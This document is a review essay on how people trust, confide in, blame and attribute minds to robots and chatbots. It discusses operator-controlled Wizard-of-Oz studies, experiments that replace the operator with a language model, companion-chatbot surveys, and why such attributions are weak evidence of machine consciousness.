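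The result also surprised the researchers because their earlier work had suggested the opposite. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) report that people in past experiments lost much of their trust in a robot after a single mistake. They tested whether the robot could regain that trust in a simulated office evacuation by apologising, promising to do better or giving people more reasons to follow it. The researchers suspect that the smoke explains the different result, because a robot may become an authority figure when people have to decide quickly.

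Later studies support part of the 2016 result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier real-world evacuation in virtual reality and found similar exit choices, evacuation times and levels of trust. Neither study examined whether people forgive a robot guide's earlier mistakes, the more surprising part of the original finding.

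The virtual-reality result has two possible interpretations. People wearing a headset know that the smoke can't hurt them, so if they behave like people in a real corridor, perhaps those in the real corridor didn't feel in much danger either. Alternatively, a virtual fire may feel real enough to change what people do, as the virtual woman's protests did in the shock experiment by Slater and colleagues.

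People are much less likely to do what a robot asks when it has no obvious authority. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Only three of 16 people on their own did so, compared with ten of 14 groups. If the robot's job explains the difference from the evacuation, reliance depends at least as much on what people think a robot is for as on what they think is going on inside it.

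### Confiding in a virtual interviewer

*It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), found that people confided more readily in a virtual interviewer when they thought a computer controlled it than when they thought a person did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people trusted a machine more when they saw more of a mind behind it. The researchers recruited 239 adults for a health interview with a virtual woman on a screen, who nodded, made sympathetic remarks such as "I'm sorry to hear that" and asked about things such as how easily they slept.

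Some participants were told that the interviewer used artificial intelligence. Others were told that she was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose her replies. In both groups, an operator controlled the interviewer in some sessions and a program controlled her in the rest, so the study covered all four combinations of actual and believed control. The operators decided when she spoke, nodded, sympathised or asked a follow-up question, and they were not supposed to know what the participant had been told.

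Afterwards, participants answered questionnaires about how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement and how easy the system was to use. Another measured impression management, the habit of presenting oneself as better than one is, with statements such as "I never regret my decisions".

| Average total score | Told it was automated | Told a person controlled it | Operator really in control | Program really in control |
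|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.19 | 17.95 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 57.68 | 58.38 |
| Usability | 72.46 | 68.54 | 73.85 | 67.16 |

People who thought a program was in control were significantly less afraid of being judged and did less to manage their image than people who thought a human was. Whether a human operator was really there made no significant difference to either. People did find the system easier to use when there was an operator, probably because the program made more mistakes.

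The effects of belief are modest. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic and averages imply about 0.39. The researchers also excluded everyone who later misidentified the controller, which seems to have removed 64 people, more than a quarter of the sample. Like excluding people who suspect an operator, this may have made the two groups less comparable.

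*It's Only a Computer* measured how inhibited people felt. To measure how much they revealed, Lucas and colleagues analysed videos of the interviews in a companion paper. Abrams (2014) describes that paper in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*. The interview questions included what people felt guilty about and which event they would like to erase from their memory. People who thought the interviewer was automated were more open and showed more intense sadness.

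Their comments help explain why. "A human being would be judgmental," said one participant who believed in the program. Another, who had heard about the person in the next room, complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." A mind on the other side can be a drawback when people confide, because a listener who can understand a secret can also think less of the person who tells it.

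This rules out the idea that more mind always means more trust. It doesn't show that people confide less when they see a mind in the machine itself, because the experiment added a human listener and did not change how aware the program seemed. Some of those who believed in the program may even have seen the virtual woman as a sympathetic character. One of them used a word that normally refers to a person, saying they were glad "to have someone listen to me non-judgmentally".

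Social behaviour also seems to help. *Twenty-Five Years of Research in Affective Computing*, from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, describes earlier experiments in which people told virtual characters significantly more when the characters nodded, used appropriate eye contact and made sounds of acknowledgement. This fits the social-response view well. People may open up most when something behaves like a good listener and they don't expect it to judge them. To test whether believing that a machine has a mind would put people off, researchers could tell all participants that the interviewer is a program, and tell half of them that it forms opinions about the people it talks to.

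### Refusing two dollars from a robot

People think about a machine's intentions most when its behaviour needs explaining. In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) had a young man or the small robot Nao offer people a cookie, supposedly left over from a meal with friends. Half the time, he or the robot also offered them two dollars to eat it. Earlier research found that people turn down such generous offers from strangers because they imagine "phantom costs", hidden drawbacks that would explain the generosity, such as poison in the cookie.

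The researchers ran the experiment online with 466 Americans, who saw a picture and read the offer, and in person with 224 people at a New Zealand university, who did not know they were in a study. On campus, an operator controlled Nao from a table several metres away, sitting with his back to it like a student at a laptop and watching through the robot's cameras. He was the main researcher and knew the hypothesis, but he followed a fixed script. These acceptance rates follow from the statistical model in the paper:

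| Who made the offer | Accepted the cookie alone | Accepted the cookie with $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a picture | 26% | 12% |
| Robot in a picture | 53% | 40% |
| Man in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot in person | 61% | 30% |

Adding money made every offer less attractive. When people explained their decision about the Nao robot on campus, seven of the 56 offered only a cookie mentioned something suspicious, compared with 28 of the 60 who were also offered money. Someone who saw Nao as a vending machine would have no reason to question its intentions, so the result looks like good evidence that people attribute intentions to robots and trust them less because of it.

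The ratings are less dramatic than the paper's subtitle, which says that people "infer bad intentions". Only the online participants rated the robot's motives, on scales from 1 to 7. Adding the money raised their agreement that the robot had hidden reasons from 2.84 to 3.97, just below the midpoint. It lowered their agreement that the robot had good intentions from 5.15 to 4.37, above the midpoint. On average, they became less sure of the robot's good will without concluding that it meant harm. They were much more suspicious of the man, whose score for hidden reasons rose from 3.32 to 5.08.

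It is also unclear whose intentions people had in mind. Many pointed out that robots don't eat or have friends, so the robot's story made no sense. Some concluded that somebody else had made the cookies, and they did not trust the human behind the robot. On campus, there was in fact a human behind it. People could have this suspicion without attributing a mind to Nao, and those who refused its cookie may simply have been refusing food from a stranger.

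Other participants trusted Nao because it was a robot. "I don't think it would poison me," one wrote. A person can trust a machine because they think it has no motives or because they think its motives are good. A questionnaire that measures only how much people trust a robot would score both the same.

Another weakness of the campus results is that 388 people noticed the robot calling to them and walked on, while only 17 ignored the man. Those who stopped for the robot may have been unusually curious or trusting. But it is harder to explain in this way why acceptance fell when the robot added money, because both groups had stopped for the same robot. The online experiment, where nobody could walk past, also gave the same pattern.

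Lebrun and colleagues varied how suspicious the offer was, not how much of a mind the robot seemed to have. Their study shows that thinking about a machine's intentions can reduce trust, but it doesn't show that people who see more of a mind in robots generally trust them less. When the offer was a plain cookie, people thought the robot's intentions were about as good as the man's, so people can attribute good intentions to a machine as well as bad ones.

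### A travel bot described as a toddler

What people hear about a machine beforehand can also change how willing they are to work with it. Khadpe and colleagues told some participants that their travel bot was "modeled after" one of four characters, and told the others nothing. A trained professional travel assistant and a shrewd travel executive sounded competent, while a toddler and an inexperienced teenager did not. The travel assistant and the toddler also sounded warmer than the other two. The same hidden operators answered participants in every group.

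| Average rating out of 5 | Competent description | Incompetent description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Usability after the conversation | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Intention to use it again | 3.42 | 4.25 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 3.69 | 4.39 |

People expected less of a bot described as a toddler or a teenager, but liked it better once they had used it. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between what people expected and what they experienced. The bot could search its database as well as a person could, but had to apologise when a question went beyond it. This impressed people who had expected a toddler and disappointed those who had expected a professional. The researchers found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used in the conversations, so the descriptions seem to have affected how people judged the bot more than how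 they talked to it.

Warm descriptions, by contrast, made people more willing to cooperate with a bot (4.23 against 3.85), and people spent about four minutes longer talking to it. In a follow-up with five warm descriptions, the bot described as a toddler again did best, averaging 4.42 for intention to use it again, compared with 3.35 for the one described as a trained professional. But when 80 other people only read about a bot, without using it, they were about half as interested in trying one that sounded incompetent (1.5 against 2.95).

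These scores do not measure trust, and Khadpe and colleagues name perceived trustworthiness as a subject for later research. Their measure of cooperation combined people's willingness to cooperate with the bot and to help it, but people may help an agent they wouldn't trust with a task. Many would rather help a toddler than a shrewd executive, for example, though few would trust a toddler to book their flights. The experiment is better evidence about reliance, since people were more willing to use the bot again when it had done better than they expected, which doesn't require them to see more of a mind in it.

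The results of a trust study are easy to misinterpret. If researchers introduce a robot as highly intelligent and people then trust it less, the cause may be disappointment with what it can do rather than discomfort with its mind. Researchers can check for this by asking people, before they meet the machine, what they expect of it, as Khadpe and colleagues did.

### Perceived mind and trust in chatbots

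Language models allow researchers to study trust without an operator. Some of this work finds the positive link that the first view predicts. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cohn and colleagues for the finding that people who see a mind in a system trust it more. The 2026 paper's own experiment can't confirm this for people, because language models played both the users and the assistant, and how much mind the simulated users attributed depended heavily on which model played them.

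In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people hold more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots. The researchers varied the chatbots' friendliness, competence and empathy, distinguishing cognitive empathy (understanding what somebody feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Friendliness and cognitive empathy predicted both how humanlike people found a chatbot and how much they trusted it. Competence predicted trust, but not how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

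So a chatbot can gain trust by being good at its job without seeming any more like a person. That matches the evacuation experiment, in which people needed only to think the robot knew the way out. The results for friendliness and empathy are consistent with the idea that perceived mind increases trust, but they don't establish that it does. A chatbot that understands why someone is upset may seem more humanlike and also give better advice, and people could trust it for the advice alone. Anthropomorphism is also broader than attribution of mind, since a chatty style can make a chatbot seem humanlike.

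The link may also depend on which part of a mind people see. A discussion in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates a chatbot's perceived intelligence from its perceived experience, much like the division between agency and experience. It warns that people who attribute mental states to chatbots might rely too much on them for advice and emotional support. Perceived intelligence probably matters more for advice, because the capacity to feel emotions does not improve skills such as arithmetic. Perceived experience could matter more for emotional support, because people may want the sympathy to be real.

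*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that researchers can change these judgements by changing how they introduce a system. A good test of the link between trust and seeing a mind would therefore give everyone the same chatbot with the same answers, vary only what people are told about its intelligence or feelings, and measure separately whether they take its advice, tell it a secret and think it wishes them well. The closest existing test is Van Straten's 2020 experiment, but the adult who explained what Nao lacked also exposed its mistakes.

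## Do the findings hold for AI systems that run without an operator?

For most of the method's history, researchers needed an operator because no program could follow an open conversation, but language models now can. Participants in the older studies wrongly believed that a machine was choosing its own words, whereas the chatbots people use every day do choose theirs. If children credited Robovie with feelings because of how it talked and behaved, people should credit some of these systems with feelings too. But if the operator's understanding produced the results, the findings apply only to the extent that a model can match that understanding.

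### A model in the operator's place

In *Scarecrows in Oz*, Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023) suggested that robotics researchers use a language model much as they had used the operator, as a temporary stand-in for a part of the robot that nobody has built properly yet. They call this stand-in a Scarecrow, after the character in Baum's novel who has no brain. For example, a student who wants to study a robot's moral reasoning could have a model translate speech into the logical notation the robot's software needs, instead of first learning to write grammar rules. A robot can also have several Scarecrows at once, which would be impractical with human operators.

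Williams and colleagues did not recommend putting ChatGPT on a robot and letting it talk to people. Language models produce confident-sounding falsehoods, sometimes repeat racist or sexist stereotypes, and can respond differently to the same prompt. They note that human operators are opaque and inconsistent too. But another laboratory can train a new operator on a published script, while it may not be able to get the version of a commercial model that the first laboratory used. Williams and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the exact model and version, the prompts and any extra training, much as Riek asked them to report on their operators.

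In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that used language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Some researchers still used an operator to simulate better conversation than the model could manage, or to cover for its mistakes. In one study, an experimenter approved the model's replies before the robot spoke them. Participants heard only the replies that a person had judged suitable, so their reactions can't show how people would respond to the model alone.

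Other researchers replaced the operator entirely. According to Wang and colleagues, Rosén and colleagues used GPT-3 so that a human performer's expectations would not influence the session. Hsu and colleagues worked for three years with people who have dementia, first with an operator controlling the robot and later with a GPT model. Such a project could compare reactions before and after the change, but any difference could also come from participants getting used to the robot or from their dementia progressing.

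### The same robot with a person or a model in control

The most direct comparison so far is a Turing test, named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) ran the test in Barcelona and reported it in *AI or Human?*. They used IVO, a two-armed robot that can move around, recognise people and grasp objects, and told 34 people that either a human or an AI would control it. For 17 of them, one of two operators typed the robot's replies, and for the other 17, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote them. The robot used the same synthetic voice and movements for everyone.

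Each person had four conversations with the robot. In two they asked it about a university building, and in the other two they decided whether to hand it a package. After each conversation, they said whether they thought a human or an AI had been in control. They were correct 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The breakdown of their answers, which can be calculated from the errors that Hriscu and colleagues report, is more informative than the overall rate.

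| Really in control | Participant said AI | Participant said human |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 50 of 68 (74%) | 18 of 68 (26%) |
| Language model | 53 of 68 (78%) | 15 of 68 (22%) |

Participants mostly answered "AI" whether a person or an AI controlled the robot. Among those who had met the operator's robot, more confident participants were wrong more often. This suggests that people now assume a robot with a synthetic voice is automatic, even when they know a person may be behind it and are trying to find out. The result is reassuring for researchers who worry that participants will see through a staged study, but it also suggests that the public would struggle to notice a hidden operator outside the laboratory. Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, acknowledge that some systems described as artificial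 intelligence may use operator-like methods, which they call arguably questionable.

The design made the operators easy to mistake for a machine. In the information task, they had to type everything and could use only facts from a document that the model also had. Hriscu and colleagues delayed the model's replies by one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, so a 50-character reply took about 16 seconds. This made the model too slow to match the operators. Based on the averages in the paper, people in the information task completed an exchange about every 22 seconds with an operator, but only about every 40 seconds with the model. All 17 people who met the model gave slowness as a reason for their judgement at least once, as did 13 of the 17 who met an operator.

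The sample was also small, with 17 people in each group. Each person judged the same controller four times, so the 136 answers were not independent, and the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, though, and much better ones are now available. Hriscu and colleagues also cite typed-conversation experiments in which people found it increasingly hard to tell GPT-4 from a human.

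This result is awkward for the hidden-operator view but does not refute it. If people can't tell an operator from a model, they can hardly be sensing a human presence. But the participants judged who was in control, not how well the robot understood them or whether it could feel. Miniota's users rated a robot higher when its operator could hear them, yet most did not name that robot as one a person might be controlling. People can find one robot more perceptive than another and still think both are machines. To measure what the operator adds, researchers would need to repeat the Barcelona experiment, asking participants to rate the robot's mind instead of guessing who controls it, and letting both the operator and the model reply as fast as they can.

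Few studies come close to testing this. Kim, Lee and Mutlu, in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), compared a robot that used a language model with text and voice assistants that also used one. They note as a limitation that they had no robot without a language model, and suggest adding one controlled by an operator or a fixed script. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a language model with a script on a robot that gave instructions and pointed at objects, and found no significant difference in usability. Participants complained that the scripted robot repeated itself, and that the one with the model gave inappropriate answers and took too long to respond.

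People who blame themselves may rephrase and try again, which flatters the program in any comparison with an operator.

### What a short session leaves out

Even a perfect comparison in a laboratory would say little about a chatbot that somebody talks to every night. Everyday use differs from a staged session in several ways:

- It can go on for months, whereas each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie.
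- Users generally know that the system is artificial, and no researcher is trying to mislead them about who controls it.
- Developers have trained many chatbots to deny having feelings, or to say that they can't be sure. Robovie's script had it insist that its feelings were hurt.
- No operator is on hand when the system misunderstands, so users have to sort out the confusion themselves or give up.
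- Nobody has written a scene in which the system pleads for help just before an interviewer asks whether it can suffer.

Most of these differences should make people attribute less mind to the machine. Children trusted a robot less after hearing that it lacked human mental capacities, and people value the same sympathetic message less when it is labeled as coming from an AI. The effect of long contact is harder to predict. If Heyselaar is right that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them, their social responses should fade. But people also grow attached to things they use every day, and there is more to grow attached to in a system that remembers past conversations.

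There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. Wang and colleagues describe most of the research on robots with language models as "snapshot" observations, too brief to show how trust and people's view of the robot change after the novelty wears off. They also warn that vulnerable people can come to depend on a robot and that suddenly removing it can harm them. A single staged session would not reveal either boredom or dependence.

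### Companion chatbots and attributed consciousness

Companion chatbots provide some of the missing evidence because they have no hidden operator and people use them for long periods. In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) surveyed 82 regular users of Replika, an app that gives each user a chatbot friend with a virtual face. They also surveyed 135 people who did not use such apps, after asking them to read a description of Replika and imagine a relationship with it. Replika ran on a version of GPT-3 at the time of the study, in early 2023.

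Respondents separately rated the chatbot's consciousness, subjective experience, agency and human likeness from 1 to 7. Users generally thought the relationship helped their social lives. On a scale where 4 was neutral, they gave average ratings of 5.16 for its effect on their social interactions and 4.84 for its effect on their relationships with family and friends.

In both groups, people who saw the chatbot as more conscious and humanlike also thought better of it and reported, or expected, more social benefit. Guingrich and Graziano had thought the opposite result equally possible, because a conscious machine might disturb people. Characters that appeared autonomous did unsettle Stein and Ohler's viewers, but those viewers were watching characters they didn't know, whereas Replika's users had chosen their companion and kept using it.

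This correlation doesn't show that seeing a mind in a chatbot makes the relationship better. People who enjoy talking to one may come to think of it as conscious, and anyone who found it empty or disturbing has probably stopped using it. The researchers also recruited users through a Reddit forum for Replika, which would attract the most enthusiastic ones. Non-users showed the same pattern without ever having had such a relationship, so at least some of the correlation may come from a general attitude, such as an enthusiasm for AI that leads people to rate everything about it highly.

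The study does establish that people can have social relationships with a machine that has no operator, and that some of them see a mind in it. Guingrich and Graziano also cite a survey by Colombatto and Fleming as evidence that at least some users perceive consciousness in AI. When Replika's maker removed erotic content from the app in 2023, many users felt that their chatbot's personality had changed, and for some it was like a real breakup. No script prompted that reaction, but it is evidence of attachment, and people can be attached to something without believing that it is conscious.

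More recent surveys cover AI in general. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) conclude from several of them, two from 2025, in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* that a substantial minority of both experts and the public find it plausible that AI systems are conscious now or could be soon. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) report in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that many lay people think sentient AI already exists or will exist before 2030.

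These answers are not comparable with those of the children, 60% of whom said Robovie had feelings. The children were talking about a particular robot that had just hugged most of them and told them it was scared. A person can think that some AI might become conscious by 2030 and still feel sure that the chatbot on their phone is not conscious. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by asking the Robovie interview questions to people who had just talked to a language model for 15 minutes.

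### Hitting a toy robot with a book

Children also show moral concern for a robot that runs without an operator. For a doctoral dissertation supervised by Peter Kahn, Shen tested 120 children, half aged 8 or 9 and half aged 14 or 15, with a toy robot called RoboMe. It was about 30 centimetres tall and had an iPhone for a head. Shen removed its remote-control functions, changed some of its lines and named it Momo. The robot used its own speech recognition to select from a small set of stored answers.

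Momo introduced itself, described its hobbies, danced, told a joke about farting and returned a compliment. The children then talked to it freely, but it had no answer to most questions and often gave the wrong one. Shen made sure every child saw at least two failures. If the conversation was going too well, the researcher suggested questions Momo could not answer. When Momo repeatedly failed at a planned exchange, the researcher carried out that part for the child. A person therefore sometimes rescued the conversation here too, but the child could see it happen.

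A confederate then came in to fetch a book and asked Momo, "How are you?" Momo answered as if the question had been "How old are you?" After five attempts, the confederate said, "This is frustrating!", hit Momo on the head with the book and left. Momo looked dazed and reported memory corruption and data loss. It did not say that it was hurt or scared, or that the blow was unfair.

For half the children, the researcher took the phone off the robot's body and stood it on the table. The phone ran the same program, with the same face and voice, but it could not shake hands or dance. The interview used the strict test from the closet study, so a child who objected to the blow also had to give a moral reason on Momo's behalf. Shen counted the results in two ways, one that included "it has feelings" as a moral reason and one limited to more traditional reasons such as harm or unfairness.

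| Share of children | Robot, age 8–9 | Robot, age 14–15 | Phone only, age 8–9 | Phone only, age 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting Momo was not all right | 100% | 90% | 100% | 57% |
| Passed the strict test, broader count | 93% | 43% | 47% | 17% |
| Passed the strict test, narrower count | 77% | 30% | 47% | 13% |

The strict test made a large difference. Among the children who met the robot, 70% of the younger group and 47% of the older group also said it was not all right to hit an ordinary mobile phone, but hardly anyone gave a moral reason on the phone's behalf.

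Across both ages, 53% of the children in Shen's study passed the test for the robot on the narrower count, compared with 31% for Robovie in Kahn's. Children therefore seem to have shown more moral concern for a clumsy toy than for a robot with a human operator and a moving speech. Much of this gap must come from the difference in harm, since a blow to the head is worse than being put in a closet. On the same count, 90% of the children in Shen's study made a moral judgement about hitting a person, while 74% in Kahn's did so about shutting a person away. Concern for the robot was thus 59% of the figure for a person in Shen's study and 42% in Kahn's. The groups also differed in age, and the two studies may not have classified reasons identically, so we can't conclude that operators reduce concern, but children's concern clearly doesn't depend on a robot having an operator.

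Momo's failures did not seem to reduce children's sympathy for it much. The numbers of successful and failed exchanges did not significantly predict whether a child passed the test, although Shen had deliberately kept those numbers similar, which makes an effect harder to find. Still, if moral concern depended on feeling understood, a robot that kept mishearing everyone should have received very little. For some children, the mishearing was a reason for concern. One said, "I don't think it's fair because [Momo] had trouble hearing."

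Others gave a reason that Shen calls artificial emotion. They knew that any feelings Momo had came from its programming, and thought that these still counted. One child said that Momo "has feelings like programmed into it" and would still be sad if somebody was mean to it. Among those who passed the broader version of the test for the robot, 36% of the younger children and 54% of the older ones reasoned this way. No child said it about a basic phone, which is programmed too. These children already knew that Momo was a machine, so telling them that it was only a program would probably not have changed their minds. Clark and Fischer could reply that "programmed feelings" describes a character well.

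The phone without a body received at most about half as much concern on the broader count. Few of the children's reasons were about physical damage. Most who objected mentioned Momo's feelings or fairness, so the body seems to have made it easier to believe that Momo had feelings to hurt. This is a reason to be cautious about applying robot studies to chatbots, which have no body.

Shen's study shares a weakness with Kahn's. Every child heard Momo report damage, so the study doesn't show how they would have judged a robot that stayed silent when hit. The study included no adults, and Shen expected very few adults to show the same concern.

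### Blame and trust without an operator

There is less evidence about blame, but it resembles the Wizard-of-Oz findings. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people saw systems such as ChatGPT more as able to do right or wrong than as able to be wronged. Similarly, most of the students who lost their prize to Robovie held it accountable, but only about 30% credited it with emotions. This difference doesn't seem to depend on a hidden operator, perhaps because people can blame a machine as long as they think it makes decisions.

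Trust may behave differently when a language model replaces the operator. Operators rarely invent facts about a building or a medicine, but a language model can state invented facts in the same confident tone as true ones. Wang and colleagues warn that fluent, personal conversation makes people trust a robot more than its reliability warrants, and that trust is hard to restore after a serious mistake. A staged session with an accurate operator would show people gaining trust in the robot, but not how they respond after it makes a serious mistake.

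However, errors do not always reveal that a speaker is an AI. In the Barcelona experiment, GPT-4o-mini made up an answer in eight of 64 conversations, and participants identified it as an AI in six of those eight (75%), about the same as their success rate with the model overall. People who don't already know the answer may be unable to recognize a plausible invention, so it would not lower their trust until they acted on it.

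### Acting alone and being able to feel

Most experiments on believed control vary how autonomous the machine seems, by showing a button, revealing an operator or describing the robot as independent. Researchers have often treated this as a way to vary how much of a mind people see in the machine. Pauketat and colleagues tested whether autonomy and sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, have the same effect on people's reactions. After three pilot studies, they ran four experiments with 2,702 people in total, describing an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

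Describing an AI as sentient or as autonomous made people see more of a mind in it and grant AI systems more moral consideration. Sentience had the stronger effect on both, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. People who read that an AI was sentient also tended to assume it was autonomous, more than the other way round.

This makes the earlier null results less surprising. In the Amsterdam experiments, seeing Nao's operator had no measurable effect on children's trust, but hearing that Nao had no thoughts or feelings lowered it. Revealing an operator is a weak test of whether moral concern and trust depend mainly on a machine seeming able to feel, because the robot goes on smiling, joking and telling stories as before. If people cared just as much about an operated robot, that would not show that their beliefs about its feelings are unimportant.

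The spillover also suggests another reading of the tower experiment, in which people who spared the tower rated the sobbing Nao as more autonomous. Its apparent distress may have moved them first and then led them to conclude that it was acting on its own.

These experiments can only partly correct the staged ones. Participants read a description of an AI and didn't interact with a machine, and the researchers measured how much moral consideration participants gave AI in general and how threatening they found it, not how they responded to the AI described. "Autonomous" also meant more than it does in a Wizard-of-Oz study. Pauketat and colleagues define it as the capacity to govern oneself, whereas in the ordinary engineering sense even a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous when nobody is steering it. Hearing that an AI governs itself could well alarm people more than learning that it has no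 hidden operator.

Researchers should now run the comparison with a robot in the room. All participants could meet the same robot, running on a language model, and be told truthfully that no person was controlling it. Half would also be told that it was built to have something like feelings, and half that it was built only to imitate them. Their reactions when a confederate mistreated the robot would show how much a belief about sentience matters when the belief about control stays the same. The study would still involve deception, because the researchers would have to correct the claim about having feelings in the debriefing.

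### Why attribution is weak evidence of consciousness

None of this research can show whether any machine is conscious, however many people believe that one is. The classic example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Its best-known version played a psychotherapist, largely by matching patterns in what people typed and turning their own words back into questions. Weizenbaum was dismayed at how readily people confided in it and felt that it understood them. Nothing in the program could have understood them, so their impression was evidence only about people.

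An attribution is good evidence only if people make it much more often about conscious things than about things that are not conscious. In terms of odds:

odds after the attribution = odds before × (rate of attribution to conscious systems ÷ rate of attribution to systems that are not conscious).

Wizard-of-Oz studies help estimate how often people attribute feelings to a machine that has none. Robovie's fear came from a line in a script, yet 60% of the children said that it had feelings. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% would say so about a robot that really had feelings, and that we gave a new robot a 10% chance of having them before asking anyone, which is odds of 1 to 9. Hearing a child say that it has feelings would multiply the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and raise the chance to about 14%. Asking a thousand more children would hardly help if they had all met the same robot and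 heard the same lines, because whatever misled the first child would probably mislead the others.

Language models make the problem worse. They learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so they can produce the right words about fear or loneliness whether or not they feel anything. Shiller and colleagues also warn that behaviour that seems human in a model may have a very different explanation.

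Shiller and colleagues' own assessment relies mostly on other evidence. It uses 206 indicators, such as whether a system is carbon-based or keeps a model of itself, and weighs them according to 13 views of what consciousness is. Only one of the 13 views counts it as evidence if a system seems like a person when you interact with it. The researchers found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively, and that it was much stronger against ELIZA. They urge caution about the exact probabilities, but the ranking is still informative. The same assessment strongly favoured consciousness in chickens, which can't describe their feelings in words.

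The reverse inference is just as weak. Training a chatbot to say that it has no feelings will probably reduce the number of users who think it has them, but that reduction would not be evidence that the chatbot feels nothing.
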